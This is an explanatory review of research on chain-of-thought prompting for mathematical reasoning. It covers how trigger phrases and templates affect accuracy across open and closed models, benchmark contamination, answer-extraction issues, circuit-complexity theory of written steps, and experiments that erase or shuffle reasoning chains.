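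Base models can be sensitive to wording. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. When PaLM 2-L was used to optimize its own prompt, it found two phrases that don't mention reasoning, "Here you go:" (61.3% on the training sample) and "Let's do it:" (75.1%), up from 32.2% with no phrase.

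*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) identified three kinds of error that remain with Kojima's "Let's think step by step": miscalculations, missing steps and misread questions. To address them, it proposed a longer instruction that tells the model to understand the problem, pick out the variables and their numbers, make a plan, and then carry it out while taking care over the arithmetic. Across ten datasets, this instruction beat Kojima's phrase, and on several arithmetic sets it matched prompts with worked examples. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reused it as a baseline.

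These phrases suited particular models of 2022 and 2023. If a phrase could lose 13 points to its rival when moved from one of those models to another, there is little reason to expect any of them to be best for a model of 2026. Researchers are still varying the wording. In 2026, Khan and colleagues added expert roles to the trigger phrase, and others reworded the request for a bare answer.

### When the bare question does best

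More recent evidence concerns the template, the fixed text that surrounds a question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models from the mathematics-focused Qwen2.5-Math family on MATH-500, using greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens.

Researchers compared four prompts. The baseline was the question alone. Another prompt put four solved examples before the question. The Qwen template wraps the question in chat markers and adds an instruction to reason step by step and box the answer. The R1 template, from the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before it answers, and ends with a tag that opens the thinking.

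| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| Four solved examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| R1 template | 21.2 | 0.0 |

Both templates include an instruction to reason, and both did much worse than using no template. On the larger model, the Qwen template scored 18.4 points below the question-only baseline. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the template also added chat markers.

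The effect of a template varies by model family. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 problems from the MATH training set and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply answered the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template, while the Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template. The test measured how often the models answered, not how accurately, so it doesn't show how much a template changes Llama's accuracy.

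Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same sensitivity while studying reinforcement learning in *Spurious Rewards*. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards had raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. They then tried five prompts on the model without this training. One was "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text followed by the problem.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Replies with a readable answer (%) |
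|---|---|---|
| Qwen default: step-by-step request in the system message | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" before the problem, no request to reason | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| Same step-by-step request, placed after the problem | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Long instructions on format and step-by-step thinking | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Dummy Latin | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The dummy Latin prompt scored 19.4 points higher than the default prompt, nearly as large a gain as training with random rewards had produced. Shao and colleagues note that other randomly chosen text does not always help.

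They also made eight models start their replies with "Let's solve this using Python." No model could run code, so any program output in a reply was the model's own prediction. The baseline was the default prompt above for the two Qwen2.5-Math models and the question alone for the others.

| Model | Gain (points) | Python opening (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 60.4 | 36.2 |
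| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 64.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.2 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | −2.8 | 18.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 22.2 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −21.6 | 15.2 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | −28.6 | 8.2 | 36.8 |

### Three explanations

A phrase might work because it gets the model to reason, because it resembles its training text, or because it makes the answer easier to extract.

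Kojima's table is good evidence that phrases start reasoning, since the phrases that gained 28 points encourage the model to work through the problem and the ones that failed do not. The Python results show that a phrase also selects the kind of reasoning, which helps only if the model is good at that kind. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python unprompted in 65% of its replies, and it was right in 60.9% of those and 28.0% of the rest. The two Llama models never wrote code unprompted, and they lost more than 20 points when prompted to write it.

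However, getting a model to start reasoning can't fully explain a prompt's effect. Moving the same step-by-step request from the system message to the end of the question, and leaving a stock "helpful Assistant" line in its place, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 13.8 points. That result fits better with the idea that prompts work best when they resemble the model's training text. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, in which case a bare question would be the most familiar prompt. A similar effect may explain why "Here you go:" worked on PaLM 2-L, if worked solutions often followed such words in its training text.

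Chandak, Goel and Prabhu put more weight on format and answer extraction. They argued that the baseline from Shao's group was too low because of the prompt, the answer parsing or the sampling settings. In the comments on the LessWrong version of their post, they cited three papers that reported about 64% for the same model. They are right that the default prompt understates the model's ability. But Liu and colleagues got 50.6% with that prompt, so the 49.4% baseline looks accurate for it.

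Extraction accounts for only a small part of the difference. The dummy Latin prompt's rate of readable answers was 5.2 points higher than the default's, so even if all the extra answers were correct, they would account for about a quarter of its 19.4-point lead. The "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default and still scored higher.

Qwen may also be familiar with the problems themselves. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the technical report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges that training data may have overlapped with test data. When *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly made calculation problems, random rewards brought at most small, unstable improvements. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8%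 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the model has already seen many of these questions with their solutions, a template may lower its score partly by interrupting familiar text.

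## Fourteen open and closed models compared in 2024

Kojima and colleagues had no large open model in 2022, so they could not tell whether open models gained nothing from chain-of-thought prompting because they were open or because they were small. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran eight open-weight models and six closed ones on the same problems. In mathematics, the two groups gained almost the same amount on average. For the baseline, the prompt asked for the answer alone, and the researchers checked afterwards how early in the reply it appeared.

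### What 110 papers had reported

Sprague and colleagues also reviewed other researchers' results. They started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, ICLR in machine learning and EACL and NAACL in language processing. They used a program to select the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice, then checked those by hand and kept the 110 that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a direct-answer prompt on the same model and dataset. This gave them 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. They excluded models fine-tuned to write chains of thought, methods that run the model several times per question, and systems that use outside tools.

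Sprague and colleagues sorted the comparisons into 14 kinds of task. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all the other kinds, accuracy was 56.1% without it and 56.8% with it. They did not count that difference as a win for chain of thought, because writing out steps takes more computation. A fair test, they argued, would give the direct answer an equal amount, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

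The 12.3-point gain is hard to interpret as a measure of the trigger phrase's effect because it mixes zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and each paper had its own way of getting a direct answer. Where a paper tried several prompts, the reviewers used the best one for each condition, which raises the baseline as well as the chain-of-thought score. In their own tests, where they controlled both prompts, the mean gain in mathematics was 27.6 points, more than twice as large.

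### Two prompts for fourteen models

The open models were two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2, three of Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma 2 9B, Microsoft's Phi-3 Small and Mistral's 7B model. The closed models were two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All 14 were instruction-tuned for general use. Sprague and colleagues left out models specialised in mathematics, the kind that reacted strongly to templates in the Qwen2.5-Math experiments.

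They ran the models on 20 datasets with greedy decoding. Four of the datasets made up the mathematical group:

- GSM8K
- GSM8K-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers
- MATH
- GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at graduate level

The zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts had the same aim as Kojima's phrase but did not always use its wording. For MATH, the researchers used Meta's prompt from its evaluation of Llama 3.1, which instructs the model to solve simple problems concisely, set out harder ones under numbered step headings, and end with a boxed answer. One MATH problem is to count the points with whole-number coordinates whose squared distance from the origin is 25. Llama 3.1 70B followed the headings and got the right answer, 12, although it wrongly listed 1 and 24 as a possible pair of squares.

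The researchers ran the open models themselves, so they could prefill the reply with "Let's think step by step". The six closed models did not accept prefilled replies, so the researchers put the request in the user's message instead. The step-by-step condition therefore differed slightly between the two groups.

The wording of the prompt seems to have mattered little. The researchers tested four trigger prompts from the literature, including Kojima's phrase and the ones from Zhou's and Yang's groups, on Llama 3.1 8B across seven datasets. The differences were usually small, and no prompt was consistently better. That fits the earlier evidence that a phrase tuned for one model has little advantage on another.

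### Checking that the direct answers were direct

The baseline prompts told the model to answer immediately or to write only the answer. Sprague and colleagues acknowledged that a model might not follow these instructions, but thought that models of the time nearly always did. To check, they recorded the character position where the answer began in each reply and averaged it for every model and dataset.

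On MATH, the direct answers began on average between the 28th and the 33rd character, which leaves room for a few words such as "the final answer is". With chain of thought, they began between the 670th and the 1,222nd. There could be only a few long replies among the direct ones, since one reply in a hundred with 700 characters of working would have raised the average by about 7 characters. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2 7B are the two doubtful cases, because their direct answers on GSM8K-Hard began on average at characters 57 and 40, when most models were below 22. Perhaps one reply in 20 or 30 from those two included some working.

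These models could reason in the baseline but rarely did, so the gains below are measured against something close to a forced baseline. The same can't be assumed of later models, since Ariel and colleagues found in 2026 that the choice between a requested and a forced baseline can change which models appear to gain most.

A low baseline could also come from correct answers given in the wrong form, which was a real possibility in 2022. Sprague and colleagues gave ten of the models eight example problems with only the final answers. This changed accuracy on GSM8K by between −0.4 and +2.3 points, so by 2024 the models were already answering in the right form without examples.

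### Gains in mathematics

The table gives mean accuracy on the four mathematical datasets, weighted equally. The group means are calculated from the researchers' figures for each model.

| Model | Access | Requested baseline (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | open | 15.9 | 53.5 | +37.6 |
| Qwen 2 72B | open | 23.9 | 58.5 | +34.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | open | 18.5 | 50.5 | +32.0 |
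| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 16.0 | 47.8 | +31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 24.9 | 54.9 | +30.0 |
| Phi-3 Small | open | 17.8 | 47.1 | +29.3 |
| Mistral 7B | open | 10.9 | 28.9 | +18.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | open | 9.3 | 17.2 | +7.9 |
| **Mean of open models** | | **17.2** | **44.8** | **+27.7** |
| GPT-4o Mini | closed | 22.9 | 59.7 | +36.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | closed | 18.1 | 48.2 | +30.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | closed | 27.2 | 55.7 | +28.5 |
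| GPT-4o | closed | 36.5 | 63.3 | +26.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | closed | 35.4 | 58.5 | +23.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 38.7 | 59.0 | +20.3 |
| **Mean of closed models** | | **29.8** | **57.4** | **+27.6** |

The closed models were about 12.6 points more accurate than the open ones both with and without chain of thought, so chain of thought didn't explain their lead. The average gain from it differed by only 0.1 points between the groups but varied far more within them, from 7.9 to 37.6 points among open models and from 20.3 to 36.8 among closed ones.

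The near-tie between the open and closed models is partly luck, because the open mean would be 30.5 without Llama 2 7B, the weakest model in the study. The two groups also improved on different problems.

| Dataset | Mean gain, open models (points) | Mean gain, closed models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +54.8 | +48.8 |
| GSM8K-Hard | +28.3 | +33.5 |
| MATH | +26.6 | +29.0 |
| GPQA | +0.9 | −1.0 |

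GPQA adds almost nothing except noise. Its questions have four options, and every model scored between 18% and 29% under both prompts, which is about what guessing would give. Llama 2 7B scored highest with chain of thought, an implausible result on graduate-level questions that suggests a problem with the test itself. Leaving GPQA out raises the mean gain to 36.6 points for open models and 37.1 for closed ones, so the two groups remain nearly tied.

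GSM8K and MATH have different patterns when taken separately.

| Model | GSM8K baseline (%) | GSM8K with steps (%) | Gain (points) | MATH baseline (%) | MATH with steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | 20.7 | 87.9 | +67.2 | 13.3 | 53.7 | +40.4 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 40.1 | 94.6 | +54.5 | 23.8 | 63.5 | +39.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.9 | 89.2 | +64.3 | 19.1 | 45.6 | +26.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5 | 85.4 | +66.9 | 13.8 | 47.2 | +33.4 |
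| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.0 | 85.6 | +48.6 | 22.8 | 64.4 | +41.6 |
| Phi-3 Small | 24.9 | 90.0 | +65.1 | 18.5 | 43.2 | +24.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2 | 59.2 | +49.0 | 6.1 | 12.4 | +6.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.9 | 29.6 | +22.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 31.8 | 94.1 | +62.3 | 24.3 | 69.6 | +45.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22.9 | 89.4 | +66.5 | 17.4 | 32.7 | +15.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.6 | 91.4 | +52.8 | 31.3 | 54.5 | +23.2 |
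| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 95.8 | +37.0 | 35.2 | 73.3 | +38.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.4 | 92.7 | +40.3 | 39.4 | 62.1 | +22.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.2 | 96.1 | +33.9 | 34.6 | 63.8 | +29.2 |

Llama 2 7B gained only 0.2 points on MATH because its written solutions were almost always wrong, much like those of the small models in 2022. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 33.9 points on GSM8K for the opposite reason. It already answered 62.2% of the problems correctly without written steps, more than text-davinci-002 did with the trigger phrase in 2022, so it could have gained at most 37.8 points. Written steps removed about 90% of its errors, compared with 85% for Qwen 2 7B, whose gain in the table is twice as large.

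The biggest change since 2022 is in the small open models. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had gained nothing on MultiArith, while Qwen 2 7B gained 67.2 points on the harder GSM8K. Among the large open models, Llama 3.1 70B gained 30.0 points across the mathematical group and Qwen 2 72B gained 34.6. However, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, whose results look most like those of older models, still couldn't use written steps on competition problems.

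Answer extraction errors distort a few of these numbers. On GSM8K with step-by-step prompting, Llama 3.1 70B seems no better than the 8B version, but the marking program found no answer in 10.5% of the 70B model's replies. When the prompt included worked examples, that share fell to 0.1% and accuracy rose to 96.1%, so the model's true gain from step-by-step prompting is probably about 10 points larger than the table shows. Claude 3 Haiku's gain is overstated, because the program found no answer in 12.7% of its direct replies but found one in almost all of its step-by-step replies. If the unread answers were right as often as the others, its baseline would be about 3 points higher. Correcting both would barely change the group means, since each correction affects one model on one of four datasets.

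### The equals sign

The models gained much less outside mathematics, improving by 10.9 points on symbolic tasks, 4.2 on knowledge, 2.0 on softer kinds of reasoning and 0.9 on common sense. The knowledge group includes MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects, and MMLU Pro, a harder version. The researchers wanted to explain the gains on both tests.

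They first trained a simple classifier to predict, from the words in a question and in the model's step-by-step reply, whether chain of thought would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The most useful clue was an equals sign, and the full classifier was no more accurate than checking for that sign alone. They then split the questions by whether the question or the reply contained "=".

For GPT-4o on MMLU Pro, 44.1% of the questions were in the equals-sign group, and they accounted for 17.1 of the 17.7 points gained. This is a gain of about 39 points on those questions and about 1 point on the rest. Some of the subjects involved don't sound mathematical, such as business, but many business questions require calculations about money. Llama 3.1 8B went from 29.4% to 45.6% on business questions.

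Sprague and colleagues attribute up to 95% of the chain-of-thought gain on MMLU to questions involving an equals sign, but that figure describes the top of the range. Across the 14 models, the share ran from 9.8% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. On MMLU Pro it ran from 51% to 98%, with a median of about 89%. Only about one MMLU question in ten involved an equals sign, so even 62% is a heavy concentration, but these questions typically account for nearly all of the gain only on MMLU Pro.

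The rule also depends on the model's reply, which doesn't exist until the model has written out its steps. It describes where chain of thought helped, but would be less useful for deciding in advance when to ask for it. The researchers' explanation is that written steps mostly help a model carry out calculations. They tested this by separating the planning of a solution from the calculation.

### Could the models have memorised the problems?

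GSM8K and MATH had been public for about three years, and developers rarely disclose whether their training data included them. Sprague and colleagues argued that memorised answers would make the gain smaller, because a model that remembers an answer can give it straight away. They gave four reasons for trusting their general conclusions:

- The study includes small models, which have less capacity to memorise.
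- Models that do badly on GSM8K-Hard when answering directly have probably not memorised it.
- Some of the datasets were new.
- The literature review covers older models trained at various times.

The argument holds for memorised answers, but models may also have seen worked solutions. A model that has learned a solution as a sequence of steps may be able to recall it only by writing the steps out, in which case contamination would make the gain larger. Signs that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen many MATH-500 problems make this a realistic concern for MATH.

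On GSM8K-Hard, which puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 60.3% with written steps and from 58.8% to 26.0% without them. Written steps therefore raised accuracy by 34.3 points, close to the 37.0 points on the original problems, which makes it unlikely that memorised solutions produced most of the gain on GSM8K. The falls in accuracy do not show that GPT-4o had memorised GSM8K, because larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder.

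### Seven methods without a baseline

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Math Reasoning Tasks* (Seßler, Rong and colleagues, 2024) compared seven prompting methods on GSM8K, SVAMP, MultiArith, AQuA and MATH, using two closed models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and two open ones, Llama 3 8B and 70B. One method was Kojima's phrase with a second prompt to get the answer. Four others used worked examples, some with a vote among several solutions, and two had the model write Python code. All seven elicit some form of reasoning, so the study measures how much the choice among these methods matters, but it has no baseline for measuring the gain from reasoning itself.

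Seßler and colleagues mainly report pass@3, the chance that at least one of three replies is correct. They estimated it by collecting *n* replies to each problem, counting the *c* correct ones, and averaging this over all problems:

**pass@3 = 1 − C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3)**

C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three replies from *n*. If one of five replies is correct, four of the ten possible sets of three contain no correct reply, so pass@3 is 60% when accuracy is 20%. Pass@3 makes an unreliable model look much better, so the table uses the reported accuracy instead. The ranges cover all seven methods on GSM8K and five on MATH, where the two code-writing methods were not tested.

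| Model | Access | GSM8K, phrase only (%) | GSM8K, range (%) | MATH, phrase only (%) | MATH, range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 82 | 34–82 | 34 | 19–41 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 79 | 79–95 | 50 | 50–76 |
| Llama 3 8B | open | 31 | 31–54 | 6 | 6–18 |
| Llama 3 70B | open | 55 | 55–82 | 8 | 8–31 |

The study concluded that prompts make little difference to large models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B but a significant difference to smaller ones. The GSM8K results partly support this, since GPT-4o's scores varied by 16 points across prompts and GPT-3.5's by 48, but Llama 3 70B's scores varied slightly more than the 8B model's. On MATH, GPT-4o's scores varied by 26 points, more than any other model's. Llama 3 8B's varied least because it solved so few problems with any prompt.

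They also ran a statistical test on the MATH results and found a highly significant difference between models (p = 0.000019) but no significant difference between methods (p = 0.72). The second result is weak evidence that the methods are interchangeable, because the four models' scores were so far apart that they could easily hide a difference between methods. The phrase alone also came last on MATH for three of the four models.

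The trigger phrase was the best of the seven methods for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, scoring 82% compared with 60% for ordinary worked examples. Seßler and colleagues suggest that the second prompt, which asks only for the final answer, made GPT-3.5's results more stable. Both Llama models did better with worked examples.

The open models do far worse here than in the study by Sprague and colleagues. With a zero-shot prompt on MATH, Llama 3 70B was 42 points behind GPT-4o here, whereas Llama 3.1 70B was only 9 points behind there. The studies used different Llama versions, prompts and rules for extracting answers. GPT-4o scored 50% in one study and 73.3% in the other, and Seßler and colleagues noticed that its long replies sometimes hit the length limit before they reached an answer. The 23-point difference between its scores, for nearly the same model on the same benchmark, is larger than most of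 the differences between open and closed models that either study measured.

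## What the written steps contribute to the answer

Finding the remainder when you divide 3<sup>100</sup> by 7 would be slow if you worked out all 48 digits. It is easier to follow the remainders of the smaller powers of 3, because each one is three times the previous one, minus as many 7s as will fit.

| Power of 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

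When powers of 3 are divided by 7, the remainders repeat every six powers. Noticing this is the planning part of the solution, since it reduces the problem to finding where 100 falls in the cycle. The rest is execution. Since 100 = 6 × 16 + 4, 3<sup>100</sup> leaves the same remainder as 3<sup>4</sup>, and 81 = 77 + 4, so the answer is 4.

Writing out steps could help a language model find a plan it would otherwise miss, or carry out a plan it already has. Experiments on grade-school problems point mostly to the second, and the way the models work explains why carrying out a plan is hard without writing.

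### Layers and written steps

The language models in these studies are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A layer can combine information from anywhere in the text, but only the layers above it can use its results. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can build on one another before the model produces a token. A longer prompt gives the model more text to process in parallel but doesn't raise this limit.

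After writing each token, the model runs through all its layers again with that token added to the input. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as increasing the network's "effective depth" in proportion to the length of the written solution.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to combine a sequence of moves, each of which rearranges five objects, into a single rearrangement. There are 60 possible answers, and the order of the moves matters. The baseline models had to answer in one pass, although their training included the correct running result after every move. Models with two layers could track about 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Models that wrote down the running result after every move were always right on sequences of up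 to 128 moves.

Models that wrote down only some of the running results did no better than guessing. A four-layer model had tracked 30 moves in one pass, so the layers can do the computation, but training probably failed to find a solution that does it.

### What the proofs establish

The theoretical results compare transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, which is the number of operations that must run one after another. Problems in the class TC<sup>0</sup> can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. In the class NC<sup>1</sup>, the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most researchers believe that some NC<sup>1</sup> problems lie outside TC<sup>0</sup>, but this is unproven, so the results below have to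 assume it.

Feng and colleagues studied two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used remainders modulo a prime number, as in the 3<sup>100</sup> problem, so that only finitely many values can occur. They also assumed that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, which grows with the logarithm of the input length. They proved two things about each task:

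- **Direct answers:** For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the network's width, some problem size is too large for every such transformer to solve correctly.
- **Written steps:** A transformer with a constant width can write out a full correct solution at any problem size. Five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how much the number of written steps matters.

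| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | At least everything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading of the input |
| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

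They found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Their positive results, in the last two rows, rely on a simplified form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier text) and small changes to the standard design.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can simulate any circuit of *T* gates by writing about *T* tokens. Each token records the output of one gate, which the model computes by looking up two earlier values and combining them. The transformers in the proof use fixed numerical precision, as real ones do.

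Li and colleagues also trained transformers on synthetic problems. Worked solutions give a model more information in training than answers do, which alone might improve its performance. To control for this, they gave some models the intermediate results as training targets but did not let them write the results down and read them back. When composing rearrangements of five objects, these models mostly stayed near the 20% expected from guessing, and only models that wrote out the steps solved the task well. When adding numbers modulo 7, which a network can combine in any order, shallow models did well without written steps unless the sequences were long.

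The same test was run on repeated squaring modulo a prime, which is closely related to the 3<sup>100</sup> problem. Written steps let even a one-layer transformer represent the full solution, while models without them were hard to train on the task.

The proofs are about what some transformer could compute with the right parameters on long enough inputs. They don't show that training will find those parameters, or that a school problem is long enough for the limit to matter. GSM8K problems are short, and a large model may do several operations in one pass, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.2% without written steps suggests.

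Feng and colleagues also set aside which prompt makes a model write steps. Their argument explains why a model should do better when it writes steps than when it is forced to answer without them. If a model would have written the steps anyway, the trigger phrase doesn't help by eliciting them, and the gain over a question-only baseline could be zero.

### Separating the plan from the calculation

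Sprague and colleagues tested planning and execution separately on GSM8K and GSM8K-Hard. One GSM8K problem involves a crowd that Courtney put at 48 people, which Kelly said was 20% too high. If Kelly is right, the plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and the execution gives 40. The researchers used five conditions:

1. **Direct answer:** The model gives only the answer.
2. **Chain of thought:** The model reasons in words and then answers.
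3. **Plan, then direct answer:** The model writes a Python program that would solve the problem, then gives the answer without working through the program.
4. **Plan, then chain of thought:** The model writes a program and works through it step by step.
5. **Plan, then Python:** The model writes a program and a computer runs it.

All five prompts contained solved examples, so these are few-shot results. The baseline relied on asking the models to answer directly, but their responses left almost no room for reasoning before the answer. On GSM8K, the answer began, on average, before the 28th character. The tables give accuracy in percent, with means calculated from the researchers' figures.

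| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o Mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5 | 20.1 | 39.1 | 32.8 | 26.1 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 10.6 | 19.6 | 42.2 | 39.3 | 27.9 |
| Plan, then chain of thought | 45.0 | 78.7 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 77.6 |
| Chain of thought | 56.2 | 86.4 | 96.1 | 94.2 | 83.2 |
| Plan, then Python | 59.8 | 80.3 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 81.3 |

| GSM8K-Hard | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o Mini | Mean |
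|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.9 | 4.4 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 3.0 | 5.5 | 15.8 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Plan, then chain of thought | 18.7 | 32.4 | 49.7 | 51.5 | 38.1 |
| Chain of thought | 20.3 | 32.4 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 38.2 |
| Plan, then Python | 44.2 | 57.9 | 68.0 | 70.4 | 60.1 |

Writing a plan raised mean accuracy by only about 2 points on both GSM8K and GSM8K-Hard. Working through the plan in writing added another 50 points on GSM8K and 28 on GSM8K-Hard, so most of the gain came from carrying out the calculations.

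Llama 3.1 8B usually planned its solutions to GSM8K problems well enough. When a computer ran the model's programs, 80.3% of the answers were right, but when the model wrote a program and then answered immediately, only 19.6% were. The two conditions used different prompts, so the programs may have differed. Writing extra text before answering was not enough. The program named the quantities without giving their values, and the model still had to do all the arithmetic at once.

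Whether Python beats chain of thought depends on how large the numbers are. On GSM8K-Hard, which uses larger numbers than the original GSM8K, Python was 22 points ahead on average. On the original, chain of thought beat Python for every model except Mistral 7B. Mistral might have gained more from Python if 8.6% of its programs had not failed to produce an answer.

The result may not carry over to competition mathematics, because planning a grade-school problem is fairly easy. In the 3<sup>100</sup> problem, spotting the cycle is the hard part, and a model that misses it may need up to 99 multiplications. Planning and execution are also harder to separate there, since spotting the cycle requires calculating the first few remainders. Sprague and colleagues did not run the five conditions on MATH.

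### Erasing and shuffling the steps

He and colleagues tested the effect of written steps on harder problems by letting a model finish its chain of thought and then altering it. They used four open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B. After altering the chain, they closed the reasoning section and began the model's answer with "Final Answer: \boxed{". The model then had up to 64 tokens to answer and could not start reasoning again.

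Erasing the chain amounts to a forced baseline. The chain was replaced with a neutral filler of the same length, random tokens, or repetitions of the question, or the section was left empty. The filler lowered the four models' scores by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, and Qwen3-32B's score by 82 points on the 2024 AIME. The four kinds of erasure gave results within 11 points of one another, so the loss doesn't depend much on what replaces the chain.

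In 2022, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of reasoning steps, and this also failed to improve their answers. Extra tokens give a transformer more positions to compute with in parallel, but the content of the chain matters because the model can't build one result on another unless it writes the results down.

Shuffling the sentences of the finished chain lowered scores by at most 4.5 points on any model and benchmark. This can't show that the order of the steps is unimportant, because the model had already written them in order. The shuffled text also still included any sentence that stated the answer, so the model only had to find it. In the 3<sup>100</sup> problem, a reader can copy the 4 from "so the remainder is 4" wherever that sentence appears, but writing it required first working out that 100 is 6 × 16 + 4.

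Shortening the chain gave results that fit this explanation. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME when the researchers kept only the beginning of each chain.

| Share of the chain kept | Accuracy (%) | Problems whose answer was already in the kept part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3 | 15.8 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 38.3 |
| 75% | 60.0 | 68.3 |

Accuracy stayed just below the share of problems whose answer had already appeared in the written steps, so the model could rarely finish the remaining work in one pass.

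Shuffling individual tokens was as harmful as erasing the chain, even though 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains still contained the answer. He and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reordering the tokens. But they proved that two models can write identical chains and respond in opposite ways to a shuffle, so a drop after shuffling may only reflect how a particular model processes scrambled text.

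A large drop after erasure doesn't prove that the problem needed written steps, either. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a version of the rearrangement task in words, where an object goes through a series of rotations, and a control in which the order doesn't matter, as in adding minutes on a clock. In principle, a transformer can solve the control in one pass. With four rotations to combine, Qwen3-32B scored 62% on the main task with its own chain and 1% with filler. On the control it scored 60% and 1%, although the researchers had expected almost no drop. The models evidently relied on their chains even where a shortcut existed, so the drops of 52 to 60 points on MATH-500 measure how much these models depend on writing, which may be more than the problems require.

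### Which subjects should gain most

If written steps help by letting a model use the result of one calculation in the next, they should help most on problems with many dependent calculations and least on problems that take only one. Remmy's prealgebra problem needs little more than taking the reciprocal of 2/3. The remainder problem needs a series of small calculations, as do many problems in number theory and counting, so those subjects might gain more than prealgebra.

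Guessing could make that prediction wrong. He and colleagues note that if a model can narrow the answer down to *m* candidates in one pass, it can guess correctly with a probability of at least 1/*m*. A remainder after division by 7 has seven possible values, so a model that can't do the calculation still has about a 14% chance of getting it right. The speed of the returning car in the MATH algebra problem has no such short list of possible values. Number theory could therefore involve more dependent steps than algebra and still show a smaller gain, because its forced baseline is higher.

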